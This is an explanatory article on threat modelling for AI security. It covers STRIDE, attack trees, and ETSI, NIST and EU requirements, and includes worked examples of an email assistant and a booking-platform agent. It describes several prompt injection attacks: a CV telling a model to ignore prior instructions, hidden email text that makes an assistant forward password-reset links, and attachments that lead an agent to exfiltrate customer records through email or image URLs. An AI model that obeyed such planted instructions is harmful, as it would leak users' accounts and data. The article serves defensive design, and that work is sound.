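# How threat modelling turns AI security requirements into technical controls

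## Threat modelling, requirements and controls explained

Threat modelling is the structured analysis of a system's design to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. Software teams usually work from a drawing of the system, early enough that the design is still easy to change. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines the activity as analysing "representations of a system", which means a team can threat model a system that does not exist yet.

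An AI security standard can require a company to give its AI system only the permissions the system needs. The standard can't specify those permissions, because they depend on what the system does, what it connects to and who might want to abuse it. Somebody has to work them out for each system, usually through threat modelling.

### The four questions

Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organises threat modelling around four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he words the first two as "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?" The third is what the team will do about those problems, and the fourth is whether it did the job well.

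Teams often answer the first question, "what are we working on?", with a diagram. Many people rephrase it as "what are we building?" Shostack objects because teams may then analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change, instead of focusing on what they are changing now. He concedes in a footnote that some practitioners worry about threats that only appear when the parts are considered together. That worry is probably more important for AI agents than for most software, since an agent may combine mail, files and web access that separate teams built.

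He keeps the second question loose so that people with no security training can answer it. The third has four standard answers. A team can mitigate a risk by adding a safeguard, eliminate it by dropping the feature that causes it, transfer it to someone else such as an insurer, or accept it. As an example of elimination, Shostack describes a company that stops collecting pictures of identity documents at sign-up after realising that it never uses them again and would have to protect them forever. Any risk that remains is called the residual risk.

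The fourth question began as a nearly mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found threats, filed tickets for them and fixed the problems. Shostack later widened it to cover whether the effort was effective and efficient, and the Manifesto's version is only whether the job was "good enough". The original version is easier for an auditor to use because an outsider can look up a ticket.

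### Where the practice came from

According to *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008), Microsoft has had documented threat modelling methods since 1999 and later made them part of its Security Development Lifecycle, the set of processes it applies to products with significant security or privacy risks. An early landmark, the short paper *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), appeared in an internal Microsoft journal. The public could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

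Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks, which people often confuse. A threat is anything that might happen, malicious or not, that would have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the threat possible. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability. They also sorted threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (they wrote "repudiability"), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

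### STRIDE on a password-reset service

Teams use STRIDE as a checklist against a data flow diagram. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) lists the diagram's elements as processes, data stores, external entities (people or systems outside the team's control), the data flows between them, and trust boundaries. Data or requests cross a trust boundary when they pass between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. Microsoft's *Security Briefs* recommends drawing processes as circles, external entities as boxes, data stores as drums and trust boundaries as dotted lines, and a team should expect an attacker to first gain access at these boundaries.

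Take the "forgot password" feature of an ordinary website. In words, its diagram runs like this:

- The user's browser (external entity) sends an email address to the reset service (process).
- The reset service looks the address up in the accounts database (data store), generates a random token and stores it there.
- The service passes a link containing the token to an email provider (external entity), which delivers it to the user's mailbox.
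- The user opens the link, and the browser sends the token back with a new password.
- The service compares the token with the stored one and, if they match, saves the new password.

One trust boundary runs between the browser and the reset service, and anyone on the internet can send whatever they like across it. The team now asks what each of the six categories would look like here. They can find most of the answers in the *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security advice, by asking what happens to a service that ignores its recommendations.

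| Category | Threat to the reset service | Vulnerability behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | An attacker guesses a victim's token and sets a new password in the victim's name | Tokens are short or predictable, and nothing limits the guessing |
| Tampering: altering data | An attacker requests a reset for the victim and alters the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site, so that the emailed link leads to the attacker's server | The service builds the link from the header instead of from a fixed address |
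| Repudiation: denying an action | A user changes a password and later denies having done so | The service keeps no log of requests and changes |
| Information disclosure | An attacker learns which email addresses have accounts | The service answers differently, or faster, when an address is unknown |
| Denial of service | An attacker fills the victim's inbox with thousands of reset messages an hour | Nothing limits requests per account |
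| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | An ordinary user requests a token for their own account and uses it to reset an administrator's | The database does not tie each token to one user |

The STRIDE categories overlap. An attacker who guesses an administrator's token has both spoofed an identity and gained privileges. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* includes the caveat that the scheme is not a rigorous classification. The overlap does little harm when the aim is to find threats rather than count them.

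A safeguard can also create a new threat. To stop the guessing, a team might lock any account that receives several bad tokens. OWASP advises against this, because anyone who knows a username could then lock its owner out. So the team also has to ask what can go wrong with its own fixes. It may sometimes decide not to fix a threat at all. Kohnfelder and Garg thought it reasonable to leave many denial-of-service threats unaddressed, provided the team identified each one and gave its reasons.

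### Attack trees

STRIDE produces a broad list of threats, while an attack tree maps the routes to a single harmful outcome. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root and splits it repeatedly into subgoals, down to individual actions at the leaves. The attacker needs only one child of an OR node but every child of an AND node. For the reset service, the goal might be "set a new password on the victim's account". The three alternatives beneath it would be guessing the token, reading the victim's mailbox and redirecting the link. Redirecting the link is an AND node because the attacker must get the altered Host header accepted and the victim must click the link.

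Once the leaves carry values, the rest is arithmetic. If the values are costs to the attacker, then:

- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child
- cost of an AND node = the sum of its children's costs

Schneier uses the example of breaking into a safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is bribing someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe now costs $80,000. The cheapest such attack is then to threaten the person, which costs $60,000. A team that looked only at the bribe would conclude that the attack had become four times as expensive, when it had become only three times as expensive.

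The numbers are invented, as Schneier points out, and finding real ones takes research. They are also of little use without a particular attacker in mind. A team worried only about bored graduate students can ignore the bribery and blackmail branches, since such attackers will rarely use them, but it has to consider those branches if it is also worried about organised crime.

### The parts of an AI agent, and prompt injection

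An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often over many steps. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

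The system works in a loop. Ordinary software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, notes from memory and any outside data it has fetched into one long text, which the model continues. If the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function such as sending an email, the software runs the function and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there.

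Prompt injection means placing words in a model's assembled input that make the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool. The employer's prompt asks for a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the candidate's CV contains a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and call this candidate the best fit. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, since the candidate never accesses the employer's system. In the direct form, the user types the attack. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) drew attention to the indirect form when people assumed that prompts came from the user, and demonstrated attacks on real products, including Bing's GPT-4 chat.

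Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, a similar problem in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Developers fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine never interprets data as a command. A language model has no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to instructions or by marking which passages are data, but David C doubts that anything will remove the problem entirely.

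TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded in one set of tests, and an average of 3.77% of indirect attacks succeeded in another. These are rates per attempt in OpenAI's own test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real deployment. But an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt were independent, which is a generous simplification, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts would succeed at a rate of 3.77% is 1 − 0.9623²⁰, or about 54%.

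David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The designer should assume the trick will sometimes work, and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Requirements and controls

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes requirements from controls. A requirement is an obligation on an organisation or, more broadly, a statement of what its stakeholders need protected. It may come from a law, a standard, a policy or a risk assessment. A control is a safeguard that the organisation selects and puts in place to satisfy requirements.

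For example, the European standards body ETSI sets a requirement for AI systems that interact with other systems or data sources in provision 5.1.2-6 of its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Developers and operators must ensure that the AI system's permissions there are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". If a company runs an assistant that summarises an employee's email and drafts replies, one control for this requirement is a mail server credential that lets the assistant read only that employee's mailbox and save drafts in it. The server refuses all other requests, including requests to send email.

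In practice, the line between requirements and controls is less sharp. Many controls in NIST's catalogue have blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires enough storage for audit records but leaves the organisation to decide how long it must keep them. A team that picks this control must settle that period before anyone can build it.

NIST counts administrative and physical measures as controls, alongside technical ones, so a training course can be a control.

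A control is *enforceable* when software applies it whether or not the model or its user cooperates. An instruction to the assistant such as "never send email without approval" is not enforceable, because it works only as long as the model complies, and prompt injection can make the model do something else. The restricted credential is enforceable. One way to test a control is to suppose that an attacker wrote the model's output word for word, and ask whether the rule would still hold. The place where the software checks the rule, here the mail server, is the enforcement point. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn against checking permissions only once, at start-up, since an attacker can exploit a stale approval long after the circumstances have changed.

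A control is *auditable* when an outsider can check from records or tests that it exists and operates. ETSI obliges developers to create an audit trail for the AI system and operators to log system and user actions. But a log can still mislead. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity. An auditor would need to see whose request led to each action.

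A rule can be enforced without being auditable, or the reverse. If a mail server refuses forbidden calls but logs nothing, an auditor can't confirm that the rule is enforced. An instruction to "never send email without approval" may be kept in a dated file that any auditor can read, yet not stop unapproved email from being sent.

### From requirement to record

The email assistant can now go through the whole sequence, and the password-reset service comes back as the target.

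1. **Requirement.** ETSI's provision limits the assistant's permissions to what it needs.
2. **System model.** The team's diagram shows email from strangers crossing a trust boundary into the text that the model continues. In the first design, a tool that can send mail leads back out.
3. **Threat.** An attacker requests a password reset for the employee's account on some website, then emails the employee a message with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the reset link. The reset service relies on the mailbox being private, and the assistant has opened it up.
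4. **Ranked risk.** Anyone can send the employee an email, and success hands over an account, so the team puts this threat near the top of its list.
5. **Control.** The team replaces the assistant's credential with one that can read and draft but not send. Some residual risk remains, since a hostile email can still distort the summary that the employee reads.
6. **Test.** A tester uses the assistant's credential to make a send call directly, without going through the model, and confirms that the server refuses it. Planting a hostile email is a weaker test of this control, because the attack may fail merely because the model happened to ignore it that day.
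7. **Record.** The team keeps the list of permissions, the test result and the server's log of refused calls, each with a reference to the threat and the provision it answers. An auditor can start from the provision and arrive at the log, or start from a refused call and find out why the rule exists.

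## What AI security standards require and what they leave undecided

The email assistant's team started with a one-sentence requirement from ETSI and supplied nearly everything else needed to get from that requirement to the record. How much a team has to supply depends on the kind of requirement. A standard can require a company to follow a process, such as analysing threats, to achieve an outcome by any means, such as a system that withstands attacks, or to install a specific control. ETSI's standard includes all three kinds.

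| Kind of duty | Example from ETSI | What the team still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a process | Create, test and maintain an incident management plan (5.2.2-5) | What goes into the plan and how good it has to be |
| Reach an outcome | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures (5.1.2-2) | Which attacks to consider, how much failure to tolerate, and every control |
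| Install a named control | Release cryptographic hashes of model components that others receive (5.2.4-1.2) | Which hash function to use and where to publish the hashes |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone who receives a model can recompute the hash to check whether somebody altered the file on the way. The hash requirement is among ETSI's most concrete, but a team can still implement it badly. If the team keeps the hashes on the same server as the model, an intruder who swaps the model can swap the hashes too.

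Outcomes are harder to specify. No team can promise that its assistant will withstand every hostile email, so each team has to decide how much failure to accept. ETSI sets no figure, which leaves the team to judge whether, for example, the 3.77% success rate of indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests is low enough. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant that only writes drafts, but probably not for one that pays invoices. A process is easier to check, because an auditor can ask to see the plan, but a company can follow a process carefully and still build an insecure system.

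### "Shall" and "should" in ETSI's standard

ETSI adopted the standard EN 304 223 in December 2025. Its thirteen principles run from design to the disposal of old models. In each provision, "shall" marks a requirement that a company has to meet to conform, while "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI bans "must" from its documents except in direct citations, so "shall" is the only word for an obligation.

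Under Provision 5.1.3-1, developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems", but their threat modelling only "should" include regular reviews and address attacks specific to AI. On a strict reading, a team that had considered only stolen passwords and server failures would meet the requirement. It would probably fail a separate requirement to build a system that withstands adversarial attacks, which is difficult without having considered any.

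The provision gives three examples of AI-specific attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious material in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker infers sensitive training data from a model's outputs, and in membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. All three concern training, which a company that rents a model for its email assistant has little control over. Such a company should worry most about hostile emails, which the examples don't include. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection, which covers such emails, in the introduction, but a team that treated the three examples as a checklist would miss it.

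ETSI only recommends regular reviews, but provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires the team to repeat its threat modelling to address any security risks that arise when somebody adds or updates "a new setting or configuration option", at any stage of the system's life. This is inconsistent with ETSI's own definition, which places threat modelling in design and development. The provision is more sensible, because a new setting can create risks without any change to the code. For example, if an administrator allows an email assistant to open links, web pages written by strangers can enter the model's input, and an attacker who controls the model's output can send data out by putting it in a web address.

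ETSI does not define "setting". A team that ran a full analysis for every change would soon stop doing it properly. A team could instead write its own list of changes that always need a full analysis, such as a new tool, a wider permission, a new source of outside text or a different model, and give everything else a five-minute check. The phrase "any security risks that arise" seems to allow a quick check that finds none.

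A related provision, 5.1.3-1.2, requires developers to manage the risks of functions that the system doesn't use. ETSI's example is a model that handles several kinds of input in a product that needs only one. If the email assistant only has to read text, a developer could block images so that instructions hidden in a picture never reach the model.

Once the team has a list of risks, provision 5.1.3-1.3 obliges operators, the organisations that deploy and maintain the system, to apply controls. Operators choose these based on "a range of considerations", including cost and the company's risk tolerance. Two companies could therefore run the same assistant, find the same threat and conform with different controls. A law firm might remove the assistant's ability to send email, while an online shop that needs it to answer customers might have a person approve each message. Accepting a risk without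 applying a control is one of Shostack's four standard responses to a threat, but it is less clear whether the provision allows this.

This flexibility is reasonable, but it also makes it easy for a company to avoid a control by calling it "too expensive for our risk tolerance". An outsider will struggle to dispute that unless the company wrote down its tolerance before it saw the price.

### What a team must decide before it can code one provision

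Provision 5.1.2-6, where the email assistant started, limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its functionality requires and makes somebody assess their risk. A programmer can't implement that yet. The team has to settle these questions first:

1. What belongs to "the AI system"? It might include a translation tool from another supplier, or a second agent that the assistant starts.
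2. Which other systems and data sources does it touch? The mail server is obvious. The company address book and the websites behind links are easier to forget.
3. What is the assistant for? "Summarises email and drafts replies" doesn't require sending. "Handles routine email" does.
4. Which operations does that purpose need? A mail server may offer reading, searching, drafting, sending, deleting and changing the forwarding rules.
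5. Which data does it need? The answer could be one mailbox or several, the last month or the whole archive, with or without attachments.
6. Whose identity does it use? If it logs in as the employee, it inherits all the employee's rights, and the server can't tell the two apart.
7. When does each permission start and end? The assistant could have access all the time or only while the employee is waiting for a summary. Somebody also has to withdraw it when the employee leaves.
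8. Which operations need a person's approval or a limit on how often they can happen?
9. Which software checks the permission, and can it draw the line where the team wants it? Some mail services bundle drafting and sending into one permission. The team would then have to put its own software in between, or give up drafts.
10. What happens after a refusal? The assistant could stop, ask the employee or carry on without the data, and the team has to decide what to log.
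11. How does the team assess the risk, who accepts what remains, and which changes reopen the question?

Which permissions an assistant requires depends mostly on its purpose, which the company alone defines. A broad enough product description can make almost any permission "required". A threat model helps by showing the risks that a broader description adds. Whoever writes it has to record, next to "handles routine email", that a stranger may be able to get the assistant to forward password-reset links.

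The provision is also limited to permissions on *other* systems. It doesn't restrict what the assistant may write into its own memory, where a hostile instruction could sit for a week before the model reads it again. The team would have to address that risk under a different provision, such as the one on withstanding attacks.

### The six agencies' guidance of May 2026

ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies answer some of these questions in their guidance on AI agents. They recommend limiting each entitlement to the exact resources, operations and timeframes the agent needs, with credentials that expire when the job is complete. Their examples of overly broad permissions include letting an email assistant write to any inbox. Under the guidance, each agent has its own identity and keys, must authenticate again before every privileged call, and may not change its own privileges.

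The agencies say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. They mention system resets and the deletion of critical records, but otherwise tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the team still has to do its own analysis.

The agencies recommend threat modelling at several stages. In an appendix of prerequisites, they recommend that an organisation do it before introducing any agent, using catalogues of attacks on ordinary software. Operators should then repeat it with catalogues of AI risks when they plan the deployment. An agent can significantly change the threats to an existing system, as the email assistant did for the password-reset service. The agencies also recommend that developers use threat models to choose scenarios for evaluating an agent, including unusual ones that its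 training didn't cover.

ASD's ACSC and its partners think it is not enough to analyse an agent's components one at a time, because security problems often come from interactions between them. They suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method with a security extension called STPA-Sec. An analyst starts with the losses to avoid and asks which commands between components could cause them, even when no component is faulty. In the forwarding attack, for instance, the mail server delivers a message and the sending tool sends one, both working as they should.

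This is all advice, and an organisation can ignore it. Following the recommendation to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks would make much of the other work unnecessary. A mailbox that receives password-reset links is sensitive, so a company that took this recommendation literally might never deploy the email assistant.

### Control overlays and NIST's unfinished project

A control overlay adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, has a control called "least privilege" that is written for all kinds of information systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says that overlay developers can select such a control, modify it, add guidance for a particular technology and fill in blanks that the catalogue leaves to the organisation.

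In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. Its two example uses are predicting when machinery will fail and screening job applicants. NIST (2026) starts from a published list of attacks on AI and matches them to controls in the catalogue. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming the "moderate" baseline, a standard selection for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, it tailors the controls to the specific use.

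Under AC-06, the entry for least privilege, the organisation identifies the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines, and applies the principle to non-human identities, including AI agents. It "considers" giving training pipelines and other services separate identities, and it restricts their accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The entry also cites the attacks the control is relevant to. This is more specific than ETSI's provision, and a team could use it to answer the question about identities, but would still have to work out which datasets each account may access.

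NIST does not change the requirement itself in any of the outline's eleven sample controls. It adds explanatory discussion to all eleven and fills in a blank in one, the control on vulnerability scanning. The catalogue leaves the frequency of scans open. For the overlay, NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so each organization must still decide how often to run the regular scans.

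One sample control, SA-11(02), is threat modelling by the developer. It isn't in the moderate baseline, so an organisation could implement that whole baseline without asking its developers for a threat model. The overlay would add the control, and developers would have to keep their understanding of the threats current from development to deployment and track vulnerabilities in the model, the datasets and the tools.

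NIST planned an overview and four control overlays, with agents last, and meant to publish the first two drafts by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended in June. When NIST updated its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 20 October, the page still offered only the January outline for predictive AI. It listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases but had no overlay for either. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

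"Super intelligence" in the title is a new name for AI, not a more powerful kind of system. An executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in the language of US agencies. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI, and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. NIST accordingly renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS but left its earlier documents unchanged, so a team looking for the project's documents has to search under both names. "SI" was already the code for a family of controls in SP 800-53, System and Information Integrity, which includes SI-03 on malicious code.

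### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding on the companies it covers. Article 15 mostly sets outcomes for high-risk systems. They must have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lives, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, which a company can hardly show without some form of threat analysis.

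Paragraph 5 also lists attacks that the solutions should address "where appropriate", including poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model err. It doesn't name prompt injection, though the last category could arguably cover it.

The Act doesn't specify what level of cybersecurity is appropriate. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph on measurement doesn't mention cybersecurity. Companies have to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to the article, also notes that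 the Act doesn't clearly define its main terms, but still matches engineering practices to the article's paragraphs. For example, it sensibly matches containers, which package software so that it runs the same way everywhere, to the requirement for consistent performance, though this is an engineer's choice rather than the legislator's.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 and gave companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, so a tool that screens CVs would probably count, while an ordinary email assistant probably wouldn't. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law,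 such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, by which the European Commission expects the Act to apply in full.

### General duties or lists of controls?

The main argument for general wording is that it lasts. Provision 5.1.2-6 works as well for an agent that books travel as for one that reads email, and it should work for products that nobody has thought of yet. Lists go out of date, as with the attacks in Article 15 and the examples in ETSI's provision on threat analysis, which reflect a time when people worried mainly about training data and misclassified inputs. Lists are also slow to write. NIST began its overlay project in 2025 and may not finish the part on agents until 2027, by which time agents will have changed a great deal. An outdated control can even do harm. For years many companies made their staff change passwords every few months, which NIST advised against in 2017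 because people tended to respond by choosing weaker ones.

But general wording depends on someone on the team being able to work out which controls it calls for. A company of three people with no security specialist will find "give each agent its own credential" more useful than "only provided as required for functionality". A list of specific controls also lets customers compare suppliers, and it leaves less room for argument. A company can describe its product so that a permission counts as necessary, or set its risk tolerance to match its budget, but it can't reinterpret a requirement to publish hashes in the same way.

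The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 entries in 18 domains. Although the list is long, its entries are control objectives, so many of them describe a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. The Alliance built the matrix on an older one for cloud services, whose entry on least privilege only requires companies to use the principle when they implement access to information systems. A team starting from that entry would face the same eleven questions as one starting from ETSI. The matrix is probably most useful for checking that a company hasn't forgotten a whole subject.

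It seems best to state the duty in general terms in the law or standard and put the specifics in a separate document that is easier to revise. Overlays can work this way because NIST can change its advice on agents without rewriting SP 800-53, but the advice has to appear while it is still useful. A few specific controls look safe to make compulsory now because they don't depend on how the model works. An agent should not be able to change its own permissions, and it should not share a credential with another agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners already recommend both, and ETSI could turn them into "shall" provisions without requiring a particular technology.

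## Drawing the agent system and listing its threats

To give an agent only the permissions it needs, a team has to know what the agent interacts with, so it starts by drawing the system. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through a full example, a customer-support agent for a small booking platform. The MATRA threat modelling method starts with the harms a business fears and traces them back to the attacks that could cause them.

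### The booking-platform agent

The platform belongs to a hypothetical developer who works alone and runs an agent on a personal workstation to save time. The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects a language model, here Anthropic's Claude, to a computer's files, programs and messaging accounts. The developer uses the messaging app Telegram to give it jobs such as checking the latest sign-ups or deploying a fix. The agent also uses a community plugin to read and answer customers' support emails on the developer's behalf.

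The agent has tools for running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), controlling a browser, reading and changing files, sending messages on any channel and searching its long-term memory. It queries the production database by running an ordinary command-line program rather than using a dedicated tool. The database password is stored in a file in the agent's workspace, which also contains the source code and the keys to other companies' services.

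In words, the data flow diagram runs like this:

- The developer (external entity) sends instructions over Telegram to the gateway (process), a program on the workstation that all the agent's traffic passes through.
- Customers (external entities) send support emails, which also reach the gateway.
- The gateway sends the assembled text to Anthropic's servers (external entity), and the model's reply comes back, sometimes with a tool call in it.
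- If the call is for a shell command or a file operation, the gateway hands it to the tool engine (process), which works on the workspace files and the database (data stores).
- If the call is for a message or a web page, the gateway's own machine handles it.
- The website, the program that processes payments and the reporting dashboard (processes) use the same database.

A team would draw one trust boundary between the workstation and everything that arrives from outside, another between the workstation and Anthropic's servers, and a third around the production database. They could draw a fourth around the tool engine, because OpenClaw can run it inside a container with no network access. This sandbox is off by default, so the model's shell commands run directly on the developer's workstation. The agent also acts without human approval.

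Van hamme and colleagues then list seven assets. For each one they ask what the business would suffer if the asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that security specialists traditionally protect. They end up with nine harmful outcomes:

| Asset | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|
| API credentials | Someone steals the keys |
| Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts |
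| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak |
| Conversation history and memory | Someone poisons the long-term memory |
| The agent application itself | A configuration change weakens its security controls |
| Production database | Customer records leak; booking or invoice records become corrupted; heavy queries stop bookings and payments |
| The platform's users | The agent sends them phishing messages |

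They mark nine of the 21 combinations of asset and property as not applicable, and at least one of the nine looks wrong. They rule out confidentiality for the messaging accounts, although the agent reads the support mailbox and can send mail from it. An attacker could get the agent to forward a password-reset link, as with the email assistant. A team should write a reason next to every combination it rules out, because otherwise nobody will look at it again.

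### Where untrusted text enters and data leaves

The next step is to mark every point where an outsider's words can enter the model's input and every point where data can leave the system.

| Part of the system | Untrusted text that can enter | How data can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Messages and attachments, including text that people can't see | A message to any address |
| Telegram | Messages from outsiders who find the account | An image or link whose web address contains the data |
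| Browser | Any page the agent reads | Web addresses and forms |
| Shell | Files and pages that a command downloads | An upload by a command such as curl |
| Workspace files | Code and documents from other people | No direct way out |
| Database | Names and notes that customers type into the booking form | No direct way out |
| Memory | Notes from earlier tasks that contained hostile text | No direct way out |

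The Telegram image is the least obvious way for data to leave the system. The agent's reply to the developer could include an image whose web address ends in a customer's name and phone number. Telegram's app would fetch the image without the developer clicking on anything, and the attacker, who owns the server at that address, could read the details in the server's log.

Van hamme and colleagues trace one attack through the whole drawing. A customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment, perhaps in invisible characters. The gateway adds the attachment to the model's input. The model calls the shell to look up other customers' records, receives the results in its input, and sends them out by email or in an image address. All this happens within a single agent turn.

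Any of the seven entrances in the table can lead to any of the four exits, since everything passes through the same model. That makes 7 × 4 = 28 routes for stealing customer records. A team can cover all 28 with an attack tree that has only eleven leaves. The theft is an AND node with two children, manipulating the model and getting the data out. The team lists the seven entrances under the first and the four exits under the second.

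The drawing also shows how little the sandbox covers. A container with no network access stops the upload by shell command, but data can still leave through email, Telegram and the browser, which are outside the container. A developer who read only that the agent "runs in a sandbox" would probably expect more protection.

### Using the catalogues

When a team asks what can go wrong at each arrow in the diagram, threat catalogues help it notice attacks that none of its members have heard of.

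OWASP has two lists of threats to agents. The longer one, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, came out in February 2025 and describes fifteen threats, including memory poisoning (T1), privilege compromise (T3) and resource overload (T4), in OWASP's numbering as reproduced in *Agent Security*. OWASP published the shorter list in December 2025 and updated the longer one at the same time so that the two would match. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the shorter list's ten entries, ASI01 to ASI10, and matches six of them to real incidents. For example, it lists EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, as a case of "agent goal hijack". These incidents are useful in meetings because a sceptical manager can't dismiss the threat as theoretical.

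MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, such as gaining access, keeping it or taking data out. This grouping is most useful once a team has identified a threat and wants to know what would come before and after it. For example, poisoning an agent's memory is a way of keeping access, so the team should look for the earlier step that let the attacker write to the memory and the later step that causes harm.

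MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, numbers the layers from the bottom up:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

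Going through the layers can help a team notice parts missing from its diagram. The booking agent's diagram has no logs, but Huang's layer 5 includes the threat of sensitive data leaking through logs and monitoring dashboards. An agent that regularly looks up customers will fill its logs with their details. Much of the catalogue is irrelevant to a small company, though. Layer 7 alone has thirteen threats, including fake reviews in agent marketplaces and manipulation of agents' prices.

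The newest catalogue is a draft called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November and will take comments on until 18 December. It concentrates on attacks on agents and has a new index of them. It arranges attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These headings help a team describe a threat precisely enough for a developer to act on it. For the booking platform, one such threat is "A customer who can send email, and who knows nothing about the database, gets the agent to mail out other customers' records"; "prompt injection" alone is too general. The entries may change before NIST publishes the final version, so a team that cites the draft should note which version it used.

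To build its list, the team takes each catalogue entry to the drawing and looks for a path that would make it happen. If it finds one, it writes the threat down as a sentence about its own system. Otherwise it drops the entry. Part of the booking platform's list could look like this:

| Threat | Path through the drawing | Closest catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's email makes the agent send out other customers' records | Email, model, shell, database, email | OWASP ASI01, agent goal hijack |
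| A web page makes the agent run a query so heavy that bookings stop | Browser, model, shell, database | OWASP T4, resource overload |
| Hostile text gets into memory and takes effect weeks later | Any entrance, model, memory, model | OWASP ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| Hidden text makes the agent run a destructive command on the workstation | Any entrance, model, shell | OWASP ASI05, unexpected code execution |
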